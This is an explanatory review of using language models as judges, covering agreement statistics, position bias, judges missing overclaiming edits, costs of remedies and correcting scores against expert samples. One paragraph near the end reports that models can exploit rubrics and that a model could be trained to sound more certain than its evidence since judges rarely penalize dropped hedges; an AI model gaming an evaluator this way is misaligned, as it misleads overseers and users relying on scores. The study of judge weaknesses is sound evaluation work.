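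Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. The judges compared pairs of responses to the same request. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs that human experts had also judged, sometimes as ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which the right verdict depends on objective correctness, for example in mathematics or code. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table shows six of the judges.

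| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

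On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, but it can't explain such a large gap. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, a gap of 15 points. With three, chance agreement is lower and kappa is about 0.78.

Ties probably account for much of the rest. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Picking a winner in such a pair would then lower a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues are right to recommend a chance-corrected coefficient, but the MT-Bench gap also reflects how poorly judges recognise ties. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was about 10 points.

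A judge's rank on one benchmark also poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where it chose the right response in only 66% of pairs. The MT-Bench ranks mean little because all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, whereas on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. A designer who validated Llama on MT-Bench alone would not have learned that it often fails to recognise a correct answer.

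These results may understate what some judges can do. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models to keep the comparison even. They also used only English text and a single set of instructions.

### Judges that are stable and biased

Suppose a judge always picks the response it reads first. An evaluator uses it to compare 100 pairs of warfarin notes, always putting the new model's note before the old one's. The new model wins all 100 comparisons, and wins them all again when the evaluator repeats the test. The judge's verdicts are perfectly repeatable, but they depend only on the order of the notes, so the new model would lose every comparison just as reliably if the evaluator reversed the order.

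One way of loading RewardBench places the better response first in every pair. A judge that always picked the first response would then score 100%, and kappa would be zero for every judge, good or bad, because the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order.

Real judges have milder versions of this fault. Norman and colleagues show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and measure the share of comparisons that the first response wins. They define position bias as how far that share is from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability in the study, 0.992, and also the largest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

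The size of these biases is uncertain. If a judge never calls a tie, a bias of 0.192 means that its verdict depends on the order in at least 38% of pairs. In the repeated runs on MT-Bench, Qwen's verdict changed with the order in only 19% of pairs. The published figure may therefore be too high, perhaps because of how ties were counted.

A stable judge isn't necessarily biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a retest reliability of 0.958 and a bias of only 0.004, and 13 of the 21 judges had a bias of 0.05 or less. Retest reliability alone can't distinguish Opus from Qwen, so an evaluator also has to swap the order of the answers. The test pairs have to be as hard as the benchmark's, because order can affect verdicts more on harder material. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict with the order in 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

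Norman and colleagues found that the judges had almost no preference for longer responses. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, though they warn that other instructions could give a different result. A low correlation is reassuring but doesn't prove that a judge evaluates responses well, because longer answers are sometimes better and a good judge should prefer them in those cases.

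### Whether judges notice what matters

Swapping the order of the responses tests whether a judge ignores an irrelevant change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also tested whether judges notice relevant changes. They chose a narrow construct, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, because changing a few words can change the correct verdict.

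Chen and colleagues started with sentences that matched their evidence and had a language model make one small edit to each. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others strengthened it, for example from "may improve" to "improves". Control edits changed only the surface, such as formatting or clause order. A model from another developer checked the edits. Three people then compared the two versions, without knowing which was the original, and judged whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 controls.

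Seven other language models then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues set each judge's pass mark so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the control edits. Without this step, a judge that changed its verdicts at random would have looked sensitive.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
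| Removing the conditions of the observation | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Control edits | 5.5% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the control edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim. They changed their verdict more often when an edit made the claim wider than when it made the claim stronger, by 12 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 19). Such a judge might therefore give the same mark to two warfarin notes, one saying that an early blood test "may prevent" bleeding and the other that it "prevents" bleeding.

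The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the changes but reproduced its grades only 41% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reproduced all of its grades but detected only 41% of the changes. Random grade changes explain little of Haiku's lead, because its verdict changed on only about 8% of the control edits. An evaluator choosing between them by repeatability would have picked the less sensitive judge.

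The study covers one construct, and most of its judges are small, cheap models. A developer's best model might detect many more of the changes. Chen and colleagues also had to drop both types of control edit that added length, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether those edits left the claim unchanged. The 94.5% therefore doesn't measure how judges respond to padding. The result is good evidence that steady judges can miss important changes, but it doesn't show that 31.9% is typical of judges.

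Researchers usually check a judge by measuring its agreement with human labels, but this may not expose the problem. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could use only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. Given the same pairs of responses as a judge, the classifiers matched the labels in 62.4% of RewardBench pairs and 67.4% of MT-Bench pairs. A judge that agrees with people on about 85% of MT-Bench pairs is therefore about 18 percentage points better than these classifiers, though it is 35 points better than chance. On RM-Bench, whose designers deliberately varied the style of both responses, the classifiers matched only 54.7% of the labels.

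There is less evidence on whether responses can be written to get higher scores from judges than they deserve. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of rubrics by Roy and others, which found that models could exploit a rubric even when raters agreed closely. The results for hedges suggest one way to do this. If removing "may" leaves most verdicts unchanged, a developer could train a model to sound more certain than its evidence allows, and the judge would rarely penalize it.

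### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Reduces | Cost | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The judge's mistakes about the subject | Expert time for each question, and the loss of questions with many good answers | Wrong reference answers |
| Both presentation orders | Position bias | Twice as many judgements, and pairs with conflicting verdicts | Other biases |
| Several judges from different developers | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | A full set of judgements for each judge | Mistakes the judges share |
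| Fixed model version | Changes in the judge between runs | Little money, but rescoring old responses after any change of judge | The fixed judge's own bias |
| Experts re-score a sample | Uncertainty about the judge's error | Expert time for each new model | Sampling error |

Presenting each pair of notes in both orders removes position bias from the average but does not make the judge more accurate. Suppose a new model writes the better note in 60% of pairs, and the judge decides on merit in 60% of pairs but picks the first note in the other 40%. The new model wins 76% of comparisons when its notes come first and 36% when they come second. The average is 56%, which understates the new model's lead over an even split as 6 points instead of 10.

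Discarding the pairs with conflicting verdicts would restore the correct 60% in this example, but it would also remove 40% of the pairs. The restored figure is right only if the discarded pairs resemble the others. They probably don't, because a judge is more likely to choose by position when two notes are close in quality. A comparison of two similarly good systems might lose most of the pairs needed to tell them apart.

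A single judge limits how reliable scores can be, and adding judges from other developers raises that limit. It also reduces errors if the judges make different ones. If three judges each pass 30% of unsafe notes and err independently, their majority passes 21.6%, but if they all misjudge the same notes, it still passes 30% at three times the cost. In the study by Chen and colleagues, seven judges from seven developers all missed stronger claims more often than wider ones, although the difference was tiny for one judge. A panel of these judges would probably have had the same weakness, however closely its members agreed.

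Chen and colleagues point out that a model's name doesn't fully specify the version, because several companies may serve the model with its weights stored at different levels of precision. A service that routes each request to whichever company is available can change the judge partway through a benchmark. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues fixed both the company and the model, turned off automatic switching, and discarded any reply that came from another company. This takes little effort, but it can't keep a judge available after its developer withdraws it.

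### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A sample that experts re-score shows how often the judge is wrong, and an evaluator can use that to correct the benchmark score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the share of responses that experts would pass, and *p* the share that the judge passes. The judge's sensitivity, *a*, is the share of good responses it passes. Its specificity, *b*, is the share of bad responses it fails. The judge passes some good responses and some bad ones, so

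*p* = *a*θ + (1 − *b*)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 690 of a model's 1,000 warfarin notes, and pharmacists re-mark a random 200 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Pharmacists fail | 24 | 56 | 80 |

Sensitivity is 108/120, or 0.90, and specificity is 56/80, or 0.70. The corrected score is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 65%, so the judge's 69% was about 4 points too high.

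The corrected score is uncertain because both error rates are estimated from a small sample, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies the uncertainty. Its standard error is about 4.9 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 75%. In this example, the pharmacists' 200 marks alone give a more precise estimate of 60%, with an interval from 53% to 67%.

A different calculation makes better use of the same data. The pharmacists passed 82% of the notes the judge had passed and 18% of those it had failed. Applying these rates to all 1,000 notes gives an estimated pass rate of 0.69 × 0.82 + 0.31 × 0.18, or about 62%, with an interval from 56% to 68%. This is slightly more precise than the estimate from the pharmacists' marks alone. But Lee and colleagues warn that such alternatives can be biased if the re-marked notes differ from the ones being scored, for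 instance because they came from an earlier, weaker model. Their own correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

That condition matters most when an evaluator compares models. If the judge has the same error rates for every model, the ranking stays the same but the gaps shrink. With the error rates above, models with true scores of 50% and 70% would get 60% and 72%. If the judge is more lenient with one model, it can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose two models both have a true score of 60%, and the judge wrongly passes 30% of one model's bad notes and 45% of the other's. They will get 66% and 72%. Pooling the re-marked notes from both models would hide the difference in leniency, so each model needs its own sample.

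Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when a judge reduces the number of human marks an evaluator needs. They compared direct marking, where people mark a random sample of responses, with a judge whose error rates people have to estimate. If the judge's own running costs are negligible, the number of marks that direct marking needs, divided by the number that the judge needs for equal precision, is at best

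η = θ(1 − θ)(*a* + *b* − 1)² / [θ√(*a*(1 − *a*)) + (1 − θ)√(*b*(1 − *b*))]²

Using a judge reduces the number of expert marks needed only if η is above 1. For the judge of the warfarin notes, η is about 0.65, so using it would require roughly one and a half times as many expert marks as having experts mark the notes directly. If giving the judge a reference answer raised its sensitivity to 0.98 and its specificity to 0.97, η would be about 9.

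Choi and colleagues tested this with eight models, each checking the answers of the other seven. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and answering model had an η above 1. On a set of questions that include images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but had an η of only 0.25. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly everything, but its verdicts are then of little use for estimating how many answers are wrong.

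This test was hard because the judges had to work out for themselves whether an answer was right. The answers were multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to written advice, but they show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a saving.

People can estimate one model's average score by marking a small sample of its answers. Choi and colleagues simulated people marking 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to the 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with each level of the model's stated confidence sampled in proportion to its share of the answers. The estimates typically missed the model's true accuracy of 80.5% by about 2.5 points. Two models measured this way would have to differ by about 7 points for the gap to be statistically significant, so comparing closely matched models requires marking many more answers.

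### Dissolved or moved into the judge

One view is that these results show reference-guided scoring has removed the trade-off wherever a question has one correct answer. The strongest evidence is that answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) found something similar for answers that need some explanation. They adapted a detective board game in which a player reads clues and answers questions such as how the victim died, and they used the answers supplied with the game as references.

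Five people marked sample answers from 0 to 3, and GPT-4.1 marked the same answers using a rubric. Two people gave the same mark 88.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched a person 87.4% of the time. These figures don't correct for chance. If the four marks were equally common, they would correspond to kappas of about 0.85 and 0.83. The experimenters wrote the sample answers themselves, so the check doesn't show how GPT-4.1 marks fluent answers from a model when they obscure a gap in the reasoning or name several suspects.

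The opposing view is that language model judges still face the trade-off but make it harder to see. Anyone can look up an entry in an answer key and dispute it, as chemists and biologists did with Humanity's Last Exam. A judge's standards can only be inferred from the pattern of its marks, and a high reliability coefficient can make that pattern look trustworthy. PRISMM-Bench kept multiple choice partly because its judges ranked the same models differently, a disagreement that a single judge would not have revealed.

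Both views seem right, but about different questions. For the short-answer version of the warfarin question, the judge only has to recognise that "haemorrhage" means "bleeding". The main remaining risk is that the reference answer is wrong, which would also affect exact-match scoring. For the written advice, the judge has to decide whether "have your blood checked soon" is early enough and whether an overconfident sentence matters. A rubric can specify in advance how early the check should be, but judges like those tested by Chen and colleagues would often miss the overconfidence.

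Many developers could afford to have experts mark a sample of responses, which would reveal these errors. If a pharmacist takes five minutes to mark a note, 200 notes from each of five models would take about 83 hours. That sample would be large enough to identify a judge that passes 30% of unsafe advice, but too small to separate two models whose true scores differ by 3 points.
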